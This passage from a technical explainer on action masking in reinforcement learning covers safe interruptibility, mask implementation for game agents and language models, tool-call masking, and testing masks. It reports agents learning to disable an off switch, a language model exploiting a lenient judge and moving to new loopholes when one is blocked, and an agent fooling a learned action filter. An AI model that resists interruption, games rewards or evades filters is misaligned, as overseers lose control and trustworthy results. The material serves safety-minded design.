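| Virtual Sarsa | 1 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | 2 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | 2 | yes | no |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both environments, because those that left the switch alone ignored the harm from the whisky and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. The results for Virtual Sarsa in Off-Switch were less stable than they appear in the table, because individual runs changed strategies during training. In a third environment, the reward-maximising algorithm learned to behave well where this affected the supervisor's decision and to exploit the reward elsewhere.

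The difference depends on whether the value of the next state reflects the actions that the agent will really be able to take. *AI Safety Gridworlds* linked it to whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaved like Q-learning, which is off-policy.

A designer can change this for Q-learning by choosing which action the program records. If the program records the action the agent chose before the whisky altered it, the whisky's effects look like part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

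The same choice arises when a program replaces forbidden actions, for example by substituting the ordinary task for the shortcut in room 1. If the program credits the reward of 2 to the shortcut the agent proposed, the shortcut's estimate falls to 2 and the agent learns to go to room 2. If it credits the reward to the executed task, the shortcut keeps its old estimate. When that estimate is 3 and the target is unmasked, the agent keeps choosing room 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises that value estimates should learn from the executed action and not only from the proposed one. A program that does this should also restrict the target to allowed actions if the agent is meant to plan for the rule.

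### Safe interruptibility

The idea that an agent should ignore interventions comes from work on interrupting robots. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in, although the designer considers the outside work more important.

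An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if it will never be interrupted again. Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Standard Sarsa does not, but it gains the property if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's uninterrupted policy, as in Virtual Sarsa.

The theorem that Q-learning ignores alterations requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which a hard mask prevents. To meet this requirement, Orseau and Armstrong limit the probability of an interruption and let it approach 1 only gradually. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise requires that agents not be interrupted all the time.

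One of their schedules shows what this would mean for a rule. On the $n$-th visit to a state, the agent explores at random with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the program enforces the rule with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$. With four actions, the probability that the agent takes a forbidden action it does not prefer is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{1}{4\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{4n}$$

The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, so the agent keeps learning about the action forever. It also keeps breaking the rule, on average about 1.9 times in the first 1,000 visits, or about 56 times if it prefers the forbidden action. The theorem therefore can't apply to a rule that must hold from the first step.

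With a hard mask in place from the start, a forbidden action's estimate depends on its initial value and on any carry-over from other states. In the two-room example, if the program keeps a separate estimate for each action, the agent never learns what the forbidden shortcut is worth. If all the estimates start at 0, room 1 is valued at 2 even with an unmasked target, and the agent goes to room 2 once it has learned the other values. If they start at 5, the shortcut's estimate stays at 5, and the agent eventually settles on room 1.

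A bad rule is also hard to detect, because the agent never collects the data that could show the rule is wrong. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, constrained training with rules extracted from agents' behaviour, which improved some runs and made others worse.

A designer who wants an agent that ignores the rule can train it without the mask in a simulator and add the mask afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong mention this option for agents that have finished learning. In the example, the agent would learn to enter room 1 for the shortcut and then have to do the ordinary task. This works only if violations in the simulator are harmless. It has the drawbacks of deployment-only masking described in the previous section, and the agent also keeps attempting the forbidden action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites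 studies in which policies unaware of a safety filter repeatedly triggered it and moved back and forth inefficiently.

### What masked PPO learns

PPO with a correctly applied mask maximises return within the restricted problem, and that return includes the effect of masks at later steps. Reboul and colleagues make the related point that when the mask is known in advance, learning is statistically no different from ordinary reinforcement learning. In the corridor, the choice is between a return of 2 and one of 2.5, so PPO favours room 2 once the agent has learned to use the shortcut there.

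Naive masking wouldn't prevent this. No mask applies in the corridor, so the raw and masked probabilities are the same there, and the returns come from actions the agent actually took.

By the same reasoning, a masked PPO agent should disable the off switch if doing so raises its return. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradients among the methods that are not safely interruptible, while Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can easily be made so. Langlois and Everitt tested a simpler policy-gradient algorithm instead of PPO, in an environment that favoured the actions the policy was least likely to take. The algorithm behaved differently from all the others, but they did not fully explain why. We can infer little about masked PPO from that result, because a mask based on the state does not respond to the policy's preferences as that environment did.

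### Evidence that exploitation moves elsewhere

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured a similar substitution in a small language model trained to solve mathematics problems while a second model judged its answers. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:", and the trained model could learn to produce these instead of solving the problems.

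In each of four runs, a rule rejected one kind of worthless answer. The model could still produce that answer but earned nothing for it, so the rule changed the reward and was not a hard mask. In two runs, the rule rejected a different kind of answer from the one the model had exploited first in the original run, and the first exploit stayed the same. In the other two, the rule rejected the original first exploit, and the model switched to another. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300.

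Lyu and colleagues could often predict the first exploit from its exposure, the number of times per training step that the model would produce the answer and the judge would accept it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

A pattern's exposure is $Npf$, where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of them that follow the pattern and $f$ is the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs with a rule, while the acceptance rate alone predicted it in none. In the remaining run, the judge accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than the model's answers in general, so the pattern offered little advantage.

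In several runs, the model first exploited one pattern and later switched to another that the judge accepted more often. A designer who closes one loophole should therefore keep monitoring the model after the next one appears.

The model used exploits only on hard problems. It rarely earned reward by solving these problems, so each accepted exploit affected the update about 2.6 times as much as on easy problems. This suggests that substitution is more likely when a masked agent rarely succeeds at its ordinary task.

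This evidence is limited because only two runs tested what happens after a rule blocks the original exploit, and the researchers had planted the worthless answers in the model's earlier training so that it would produce them often enough. Still, the results show that a rule against one exploit can work as written and fail to stop exploitation.

### Writing rules with substitutes in mind

A rule that forbids an effect blocks more ways of causing it than a rule that forbids a named action. In the strategy game, a ban on gambling with low reserves still allows a reckless advance. A rule against any action that could leave the player with no reserves on the next turn would block both, as well as any action with the same risk that a later version of the game might add. The shields described earlier, such as those in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, are rules of this kind.

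Oh and colleagues prove that such a rule need not reduce reward any more than the safety requirement does. Their filter starts from a list of failure states and looks ahead in the same way as the rule for the water tank, blocking no more actions than necessary. An agent that learns an optimal policy with this filter and then runs with it gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The agent still adapts to the filter, but it cannot reach a listed failure state by doing so.

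In tests on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in a circle, an approximate filter that simulated a safe stop before allowing each action had no violations in five runs per task. Another approximate filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Agents with either filter received at least as much reward as agents trained by those two methods.

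The theorem assumes a perfect filter and a complete list of failures. If the designer lists the result of the shortcut in room 1 but not the result in room 2, even a perfect filter will not block the shortcut in room 2. Predicting effects also requires a model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a shield that requires a model of only the part of the environment that is relevant to safety. Agents trained with this shield are safe and earn close to the best possible reward, but it enlarges the state and action spaces, which may slow training.

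The agent may also find a way to change the facts that the rule depends on. If the game allows borrowing, a player with reserves of 15 could borrow 10, gamble legally and repay the loan. A rule based on reserves minus debts would prevent this. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) lists ten types of loophole in written rules, several of which are useful to check for in a mask. One is manipulating the labels that determine who qualifies for something, much as the loan makes the player eligible to gamble. Another is coordination between parties that a rule treats as independent, as when a masked agent leaves the forbidden move to an unmasked ally.

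If the condition that triggers a mask is itself learned, the policy may also learn to evade it. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter.

Designers should therefore consider masking the approach to a forbidden act as well as the act itself. In Off-Switch, this means blocking the move onto the button. In the two-room example, a designer who can't list every shortcut in room 2 could mask its door. The agent would do the ordinary task in room 1 but lose access to any legitimate work in room 2. This loss grows with the number of useful things the agent can reach only through the masked step.

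If the reward function rewards the forbidden result, the designer should correct it as well as masking actions. In the example, a mask that leaves both rooms open has to block every route that earns more reward than the ordinary task's 2, and missing one is enough to divert the agent. If shortcuts earned no reward, the ordinary task in room 1 would be the best choice even without a mask. The mask would only have to block forbidden actions the agent tried by mistake or while exploring, and the agent would gain nothing by looking for a way around it.

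This correction is harder when the reward is legitimate. For example, the winnings from a gamble should count towards the player's score, and the designer objects only to the risk of ruin. The designer can then leave the winnings in the reward and combine the mask with a penalty for ruin, as discussed earlier.

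## Masks on the output of a language model

A language model is also a policy over a discrete list of actions, which are its tokens (words or pieces of words). The state is the text so far. At each step the program draws one token from the policy and adds it to the text. In reinforcement learning the reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Setting a token's logit to negative infinity prevents the model from choosing it, just as it does for a move in a game. The list of tokens is much longer than the list of moves, often more than 100,000 entries, and one decision may take several tokens. A designer's rule usually concerns the whole string, but the mask acts on one token at a time.

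### From a grammar to a mask

A grammar defines which strings are valid, such as well-formed database queries. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes grammar-constrained decoding, in which a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next, and the program removes the rest. The parser allows a token only if some valid string begins with the resulting text, which is the same look-ahead condition as for the water tank. The model therefore never runs out of allowed tokens, although it can still hit a length limit before it finishes.

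A list of legal chess moves or permitted tools is a small grammar. Suppose an agent can call tools named search, read_file and read_mail. The program arranges the names in a tree whose branches are tokens. After "read_", the next token can be "file" or "mail". If the designer forbids read_mail, it can only be "file".

The model's tokens rarely match the units of the grammar. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, explain that the program has to work out how the two correspond, which is hard to do efficiently. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a grammar with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. A model may write "b" and "v" as separate tokens, so the program has to track its position inside an unfinished word to compute the mask.

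### Masking each token and conditioning on the whole output

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Without a mask, the model reaches a permitted ending 1% of the time after A and always after B. The mask allows both tokens because both can lead to a permitted output, so A still has probability 0.9. After A, later masks force the model into an ending it would otherwise have produced only 1% of the time.

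Alternatively, the program could condition on the whole output by letting the model write complete outputs freely and discarding those that break the rule. Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 would begin with A, and 9 of these would follow the rule, as would all 100 that begin with B. Of the 109 remaining outputs, 9 (8%) would begin with A.

| First token | Raw probability | Chance of a permitted ending | Masked | Conditioned |
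|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90% | 8% |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 92% |

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the exact rule. If $h(x)$ is the probability that the raw model, continuing from the text $x$, ends with a permitted output, then the conditioned probability of the next token $v$ is

$$p(v \mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

For A, this is 0.9 × 0.01/0.109 = 0.083. A hard mask in effect treats $h(xv)$ as 1 whenever it is above zero and then rescales.

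Masking and conditioning agree for a single action, which is why redrawing a forbidden action until an allowed one appears gives the same probabilities as a mask. Over several steps, redrawing each forbidden token as it appears is equivalent to masking, while redrawing the whole output until it is allowed is equivalent to conditioning.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, asked Mixtral, an open language model, for a binary string that ends with a 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then used a mask to impose a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1. The model's first digit was about equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a 0 left 00000 as the only possible output. With the mask, only 30% of the strings ended with a 1.

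Masking can also change the meaning of a sentence. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose most probable words, "great" and "huge", are outside the grammar. The most probable word left is "real", which leads to "real disaster" where the correct output was "major success".

The same thing happens in games when a designer adds a mask after training. In the two-turn game described earlier, suppose an agent trained without the mask advances in 90% of games and then gambles 99% of the time, the same probabilities as in the token example. With the mask, the agent still advances in 90% of games but then has to hold, so its average return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. Conditioning on games that obey the rule would lower the share of games in which it advances to 8% and raise the average return to 3.75. This increase would occur only because the agent seldom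 obeyed the rule after advancing. Conditioning doesn't take returns into account, so it doesn't replace training with the mask.

### Estimating the chance of a permitted ending

Computing $h$ exactly requires summing the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is not feasible for a real model. Discarding whole outputs avoids this calculation but takes an average of 1/0.109 = 9.2 attempts in the example, and far more under a strict grammar.

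Park and colleagues' 2024 method, ASAp, learns $h$ from earlier outputs. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every text that could still become valid, so the first output is drawn as under ordinary masking. After each output, it works backwards through the text and subtracts the probability of the tokens that the mask removed. In the example, if the first draw is A and the permitted ending is a single token, the estimate of $h$ after A falls to its true value of 0.01, and the next draw gives A its correct probability of 8%. The estimates never fall below the true values, and Park and colleagues prove that they converge to those values.

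Convergence is slow for longer outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that this happens because the program has to come across each invalid output before it can subtract it, and the number of invalid outputs can grow exponentially with length.

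SHIM, the method of Özgü and colleagues, does this work in advance. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unmasked outputs from the model and record which are valid. They then train a small model to predict validity from the parser's position in the grammar and the candidate token. During generation, the program adds the logarithm of this prediction to each allowed logit. The forbidden logits stay at negative infinity, so the guarantee still holds.

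On average, the better versions of SHIM brought the distribution four to five times closer to the conditioned one than masking did, measured by KL divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. ASAp took up to 20 times as long. SHIM's prediction is approximate because two texts at the same position in the grammar can have different chances of ending validly. SHIM also needs enough valid outputs to learn from, and a model that breaks the rule in nearly every output would produce very few.

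### Whether training under the mask repairs the distortion

Training under the mask usually improves the outputs but doesn't in general restore the conditioned distribution. If the permitted endings after A get less reward than those after B, a correctly masked policy gradient makes A less probable. If they get more, the gradient raises A's probability above 90%, although conditioning would make it 8%.

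One common addition to the reward does aim at the conditioned distribution. Laboratories often penalise the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen copy of the original. Suppose this is the only objective, the model in training has the mask, and the frozen copy does not. If $x$ is the probability of A and each first token has one permitted ending, the penalty is

$$x \ln \frac{x}{0.009} + (1-x) \ln \frac{1-x}{0.1}$$

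which is smallest at $x$ = 0.009/0.109 = 0.083, exactly the conditioned value. If the program masks the frozen copy as well, 0.9 replaces 0.009 in the formula, the minimum moves to 0.9, and training preserves the distortion. A programmer who applies the mask to both models for the sake of consistency would therefore lose the correction. Any further reward moves the policy away from the conditioned distribution again.

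Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes under a grammar mask. They had no correct answers to train on, so they rewarded an output for being probable under the frozen model and for letting that model reconstruct the input. They sampled outputs under the mask but computed the rewards and updates from raw probabilities. They chose this naive masking for the update because rescaling hides how improbable a valid token was. After A, for example, the mask raises the probability of the only permitted ending from 0.01 to 1.

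Across three tasks, the trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than the untrained ones under the same mask. The largest gain was in translating English into written labels for signs, where the smallest model's score rose from 34.2 to 57.0. On a classification task, reweighting ten samples for each answer without changing the model scored 44.2, compared with 40.0 for training.

These scores measure the quality of a single output, because the models always took the most probable allowed token. They don't show that the probabilities match the conditioned ones, and the reward isn't designed to make them match. In the example, the output that begins with B is more probable under the frozen model, so an agent that maximised this part of the reward would always choose B instead of choosing it 92% of the time.

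The published loss also includes a term meant to keep the model close to the frozen copy. As written, the term's derivative doesn't contain the frozen copy's probabilities, so it subtracts the same constant from every advantage and can't make the correction described above. The model also needs new training for each new grammar, so the method is a poor fit for a rule that the designer expects to change.

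### Verbalized Action Masking

*VAM* (Verbalized Action Masking) writes the allowed moves into the prompt instead of changing the logits. The model receives a chess position, the full list of legal moves and a list of allowed moves. It reasons in text and then writes one move between two tags. If the move is on the allowed list, the reward is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw, as estimated by the chess engine Stockfish. An unreadable, illegal or unlisted move ends the attempt with a fixed penalty.

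The masking is meant to make the model try more moves, not to ban bad ones. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, so it learns little when all the answers are the same. For each position, the model first gives eight answers with every legal move allowed. If none of them is the engine's best move, the program removes the moves the model has just chosen and samples eight more answers, for up to four rounds.

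The starting models rarely found the best move unaided. In attempts collected for a separate baseline, the smaller model gave the recorded solution 5.7% of the time. If that chance were the same for every position, 62% of groups of eight answers would not include the solution.

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 100,000 positions and tested them on 10,000 other puzzles. With Verbalized Action Masking, both sizes solved more puzzles than models trained with ordinary GRPO, and the small model did better than the large one without it. Models trained on positions from games against Stockfish also made better moves in full games. However, some of the gain may come from the wording of the prompt, because the Verbalized Action Masking prompt also describes the allowed moves as often promising and gives more advice on how to compare them.

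The model can still write a move that is missing from the list, so this is not a hard mask. The penalty makes such moves rarer, and a program rejects any that remain, as a post-posed shield would. In the full games, the model forfeited if it failed to write a legal move in three attempts. A hard mask would arrange the allowed moves in a tree and, as the model writes its move, remove every token that does not continue one of them.

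Writing the list in the prompt lets the model take the restriction into account while it reasons, which a mask on the final move does not. With only the mask, the model might reason at length toward a knight move that the mask then blocks, and the output would be whichever allowed move had the highest remaining score. A designer who needs a guarantee that the move is allowed can use the mask as well as the prompt.

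### Keeping the same tokens in training and generation

Many programs that generate text already apply a hard mask to remove very improbable tokens, which are often mistakes, rather than to impose a designer's rule. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$.

These masks depend on the policy's own parameters, so the proof that masked policy gradients are valid doesn't directly cover them. In practice, implementations hold the set of allowed tokens fixed while computing the update. An early method in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) took the top-p set from a copy of the policy that was updated only periodically.

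Naive masking also occurs when a language model generates text from a restricted set of tokens but the update uses the whole vocabulary. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight Chinese model, this mismatch invalidates the probability ratio between the old and new policies and destabilises training. DeepSeek's remedy, Keep Sampling Mask, stores the set for each token and reapplies it during the update, as with the masks for games. Combining this with top-p sampling kept the model's language consistent.

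The mismatch is small for a single token but compounds over a long answer. If the kept tokens typically hold 95% of the raw probability, each ratio starts at 0.95 instead of 1, well within PPO's usual limits. Some algorithms instead use the ratio for a whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' ratios and would be about 5 × 10^−23 after 1,000 tokens. Recomputing the set of kept tokens from the new policy wouldn't solve the problem, because a token that the model has already written might no longer be in the set and would then have a probability of zero.

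*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the same remedy in a later series of models and reports negligible overhead. For top-p sampling, the program copies one bit per vocabulary entry from the graphics processor. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that would be about 19 kilobytes per token of text.

*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask to deal with rounding errors. Laboratories usually generate text with one program and compute updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. If each logit is off by at most $\epsilon$, the error in the log of a token's probability $p$ is at most about $2\epsilon(1-p)$, which is close to zero for a nearly certain token and largest for rare ones. Li and colleagues therefore remove from both programs every token whose probability is less than about 2.3 millionths of the most probable token's.

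In their test on mathematics problems, training collapsed early without this mask and stayed stable with it. The mask changes the objective slightly, and they prove an upper bound on that change, which grows with the length of the answer. If the mask removed 0.001% of the probability at every step, the bound for a 16,384-token answer would be 0.16, on a reward between 0 and 1. They report that the mask removes almost no probability in nearly all contexts.

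A designer who adds a rule to a system with top-p sampling has to apply the rule before the top-p cutoff. In the running example, gamble has a raw probability of 0.579, so top-p sampling with $p$ = 0.5 keeps only gamble. If the program then applies the rule, no action is left. If the program applies the rule first, the rule removes gamble, the probability of hold rises to 0.506, and top-p sampling keeps hold.

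### Barred words and barred tool calls

A mask can prevent a model from writing a given string, but the model can express the same meaning in other words. If a designer masks the token "gamble", the model can still build the word from smaller tokens. A program that tracks the whole text can block the word however it is built, but "bet", "wager" and "put it all on red" remain, as do the equivalents in other languages. Masking these too would block harmless sentences, such as advice not to bet. If the reward depends on what the text achieves, training will favour whichever permitted wording achieves it, as with the substitutes described in the previous section.

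*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) trains a model to write the label of a conversational strategy first and then the reply. Training restricts the label to a tree of valid names, for both the old and new policies, but leaves the wording of the reply unrestricted. A designer of such a system could reliably remove the label for an appeal to guilt, but the model could still make the reader feel guilty under another label.

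A tool call is different because it has an effect only if a program recognises the tool's name and runs it. If the mask removes that name wherever a call can appear, the model can't call the tool, and describing the tool in ordinary text doesn't run it. The program that runs the tools can also reject any call to a tool that isn't on the allowed list, which is a sensible backup even with a mask.

Masking tool names can still cause the distortion described above. Suppose a model opens a tool call 90% of the time and names the forbidden tool in 99% of those calls. With that name masked, the model calls some other tool 90% of the time, up from 0.9% without the mask. The designer can reduce these unwanted calls by adding an option to cancel the call and, as in Verbalized Action Masking, by listing the available tools in the prompt.

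Barring one tool call also leaves the model other ways to do the same thing. If the designer forbids a tool that deletes files but allows one that runs typed commands, the model can delete files with a command. The mask permits the command tool's name, and the harmful part is in the argument, which is free text. To prevent deletion, the designer has to remove the command tool as well or run it under an account that can't delete files.

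## Testing a masked policy and measuring what the rule costs

A mistake in a mask rarely stops the program. The agent trains and earns reward as usual even though the mask forbids the wrong action or no action. It is best to test the rule alone first, then the training program, then the deployed system, because a wrong rule makes the later results meaningless.

### Testing the rule without an agent

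The designer makes a few states by hand and writes down the correct allowed set for each. With a threshold of 20, reserves of 19 should exclude gamble and reserves of 20 should allow it. Typical errors fail in recognisable ways:

- If the code forbids gambling at "20 or below" instead of "below 20", only the state with exactly 20 fails.
- If the code swaps 1 and 0, the low-reserve state allows only gamble, and the state with ample reserves allows nothing.
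- If the code reads the network's scaled input, in which reserves of 40 might appear as 0.4, it forbids gambling in every state.

Without this test, the scaling error could go unnoticed, because the agent would simply never gamble and earn somewhat less.

Hand-made states cover only the cases the designer thinks of. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees and LLMs*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the conditions that decide which actions a simulated robot may take at each stage of a task. Before training, they checked these conditions with a solver, a program that searches for cases that break a logical condition. In one task the agent has to open a door, and the model's first condition for finishing this stage was that the door is open. The solver found that this condition did not stay true, because an agent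 standing in the doorway hides the door, whose state then reads as −1. The masks published for that stage would then have let the agent turn, or operate a door, but not step forward, so it might have been stuck there. The language model corrected the condition after seeing the failure.

The solver took less than ten minutes to check each set of correct conditions. It needs a model of the environment and examines only sequences of a fixed length. It checked the conditions that select a mask, but not the actions listed in each mask.

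The next test checks that the allowed set is never empty. If there are too many states to list, the designer can let an agent that picks random allowed actions play for a long time, and stop the program whenever no action remains. A random agent is better for this than a trained one because it reaches more unusual states. If 10,000 independently drawn states contain no empty set, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or 300 cases in a million steps. Without an explicit check, an empty set produces either an error or a random forbidden action, depending on the constant used for masking.

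### Testing the training program

Before PPO first changes the network, the ratio of new to old probabilities should be 1 for every stored action. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) recommends this check for any PPO program. Any other value means the update computed different probabilities from the ones the agent acted on, possibly because the mask was missing or mismatched.

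The designer should check the smallest and largest ratios, because an average can hide the error. Suppose the update omits the mask, the rule applies in 2% of steps, and the ratio in those steps is 0.42, as in the running example. The average ratio is then 0.988, which could be mistaken for rounding error. The same guide suggests watching the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which usually stays below 0.02. Here it would be about 0.017, so it wouldn't reveal the error either.

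If the program leaves the mask out of both probabilities, every ratio is still 1 and the test passes. To catch this error, the designer also takes one state where the rule applies, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and confirms that it is exactly zero for every forbidden action.

### Checking the logs and the deployed system

During training, the program should log each state together with the action the environment carried out. A separate script then applies the rule to every logged state and counts the forbidden actions. The count must be zero, because even one forbidden action is the result of a bug rather than chance.

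The pattern of violations often identifies the bug. If they occur only on the first step after reserves fall below 20, the program is probably using the mask from the previous state. If they occur only in evaluation runs, the evaluation code probably omits the mask. The script should also count the states in which the rule applied, because a log with no low-reserve states would show no violations even without a mask.

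Gaps in hand-written masks are common. *Lux S2* (Weights & Biases, 2023), a developer's log for a game-playing agent, records that the mask did not cover invalid transfers. Kristensen and Burelli found during evaluation that their mask for a mobile puzzle game let some invalid moves through. A gap is harder to notice when the mask enforces a designer's rule, because the forbidden move works normally in the game and shows up only in the logs.

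Training and deployment should call the same function for the rule, since two versions can differ in a threshold, a unit or a rounding step. The designer can test for such differences by feeding several thousand logged training states to the deployed system and checking that it produces the same masks as in training. However, someone should write the script that checks the logs separately, working from the rule's description, because a script that calls the same function would repeat any mistake in it.

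In a last test, the designer replaces the network with one that always gives gamble a logit of 50 and runs the deployed system in low-reserve states. If the mask is missing, the agent gambles almost every time. With a trained policy that rarely gives gamble a high probability, the same fault could go unnoticed for weeks.

### How a hard mask broke training in a puzzle game

In 2020, Kristensen and Burelli trained PPO agents to play Lily's Garden, a mobile game in which the player clicks on groups of matching pieces. Each agent had 117 actions, one for each square of the board. The hard mask left the logits of valid moves unchanged and added negative infinity to the logits of invalid ones. Rewards rose quickly at first because the agent no longer lost points for invalid moves, but after about 1.5 million steps, training collapsed and the rewards became undefined.

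According to Kristensen and Burelli, the raw policy had put 100% of its probability on an invalid move and none on the others. The mask then removed that move, leaving a list that contained only negative infinity. The program picks its action by taking the maximum of this list, so the result was meaningless.

This explanation is incomplete, because adding a mask to finite logits can't produce such a list. Valid moves keep their finite logits, however small their probabilities. Either the mask marked no move as valid, or the valid entries were already negative infinity before masking. The latter could happen if the program masked the logarithms of rounded probabilities instead of the logits. Suppose gamble's logit in the running example grows to 120 while hold, trade and advance stay at 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Hold's unmasked probability is then about $e^{-119}$, which single precision rounds to zero,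 and the logarithm of zero is negative infinity. The same happens to trade and advance, and the mask removes gamble, so no move is left. Masking the original logits still gives hold a probability of 0.506. A unit test for this fault raises a forbidden logit to 200 and checks that the masked probabilities don't change.

It is also unclear why the raw policy favoured an invalid move so strongly, since a correct masked update does not directly push the policy towards such a move. Kristensen and Burelli describe applying the mask when the program samples an action. If the update used raw probabilities, bad outcomes after valid moves could have raised the probability of invalid ones, as in the naive masking explained earlier.

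They tested their agents without a mask, and the hard-masked agent chose valid moves less often than a random player. They take this as support for their explanation. However, according to their list of models, they tested the version from 6.5 million steps, long after the collapse, so the test provides little evidence about the policy that led to it.

The agent with a soft mask, an extra layer in the input that marks valid moves, trained without trouble. It levelled off after about 0.5 million steps, compared with 4 million for a similar agent without a mask, and completed levels more often than any other agent. Kristensen and Burelli therefore recommend the soft mask. That is reasonable for invalid moves, which only waste a turn, but a soft mask can't enforce a designer's rule. The alternative they mention from Unity's library can't either, because it adds a small probability to every action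 so that none is exactly zero. A designer can instead give the network the mask as an input and also apply it to the logits.

### Defining the cost of a rule

The cost of a rule is the best return attainable without it minus the best return attainable with it:

$$C = J^* - J^*_{\text{rule}}$$

The rule can never raise the best possible return, because any policy that obeys the rule is also available without it. In the two-turn game described earlier, the best return is 6 without the rule and 4 with it, so the rule lowers it by 2. This difference covers only what the reward measures, so if the reward doesn't count the ruin that the rule is meant to prevent, the rule's benefit has to be measured separately.

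In a game small enough to list every state, a program can calculate both terms exactly by solving the game twice. Otherwise the designer has to train one agent with the mask and one without, and neither is likely to reach its best possible return. If $g$ is the shortfall of the unmasked agent and $g_{\text{rule}}$ that of the masked one, the measured difference is

$$\hat{C} = C - (g - g_{\text{rule}})$$

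Suppose that in the two-turn game, after a fixed amount of training, the unmasked agent averages 3.5 and the masked agent averages 3.9. Their attainable maximums are 6 and 4, so they fall short by 2.5 and 0.1, and the measured cost is 2 − (2.5 − 0.1) = −0.4. The rule appears to raise the return by 0.4, although it lowers the attainable maximum by 2. The masked agent learns faster because it has fewer actions to try. With longer training, the unmasked agent might overtake it.

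A designer should therefore train both agents until their returns stop rising, though a flat curve can also mean that an agent is stuck. Returns also vary randomly between runs. If their standard deviation is 1, the difference between two averages of four runs has a standard error of 0.71. Reducing the standard error to 0.25, which is enough to detect a loss in return of about 0.5, takes 32 runs of each agent.

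### What experiments with restricted actions measured

*Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared larger and smaller action sets in several video games. In the shooting game Doom, the smallest set let the agent only move forward, turn left and, where needed, attack. In the harder scenarios, this restriction led to worse results within the available training time than a set that also included right turns, backward steps and sideways steps. In Obstacle Tower, a game of climbing through generated levels, every agent that could move backward learned more slowly, probably because random backward steps cancel forward ones. In a StarCraft II task about producing soldiers, removing every unnecessary action raised the final score considerably. The best attainable score was presumably unchanged, so the gain came from easier learning.

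Across six Atari games, there was no clear difference on average between agents with all 18 joystick and button combinations and agents with only the ones each game uses. In the racing game Enduro, however, agents with all 18 did better than agents with only the nine that the game uses, although the extra nine add nothing new. Removing them does not lower the best achievable score, so the difference came entirely from how training went.

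*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* gives a more recent comparison, in a driving simulator. The full action set paired each of 11 steering values from −0.5 to 0.5 with two throttle settings. One restriction kept only the five steering values from −0.2 to 0.2, and another masked any value more than 0.2 from the current one. The table gives the average reward, with the share of drives that reached the goal in brackets.

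| Test routes | Full set | Five steering values | Mask around current steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 16,807 (50%) | 21,217 (75%) | 23,030 (100%) |
| one turn | 45,105 (75%) | 51,047 (50%) | 53,974 (25%) |
| several turns | 48,458 (50%) | 42,210 (50%) | 43,648 (50%) |
| whole training route | 137,167 (100%) | 129,792 (100%) | 130,143 (100%) |

On the first two kinds of route, both restrictions appear to increase the reward. A restriction can't raise the best reward an agent could achieve, so the unrestricted agent must have fallen short of its best there. On the other two, the restrictions appear to reduce the reward by 5% to 13%. That reduction could be real, but each agent had only five test drives per route.

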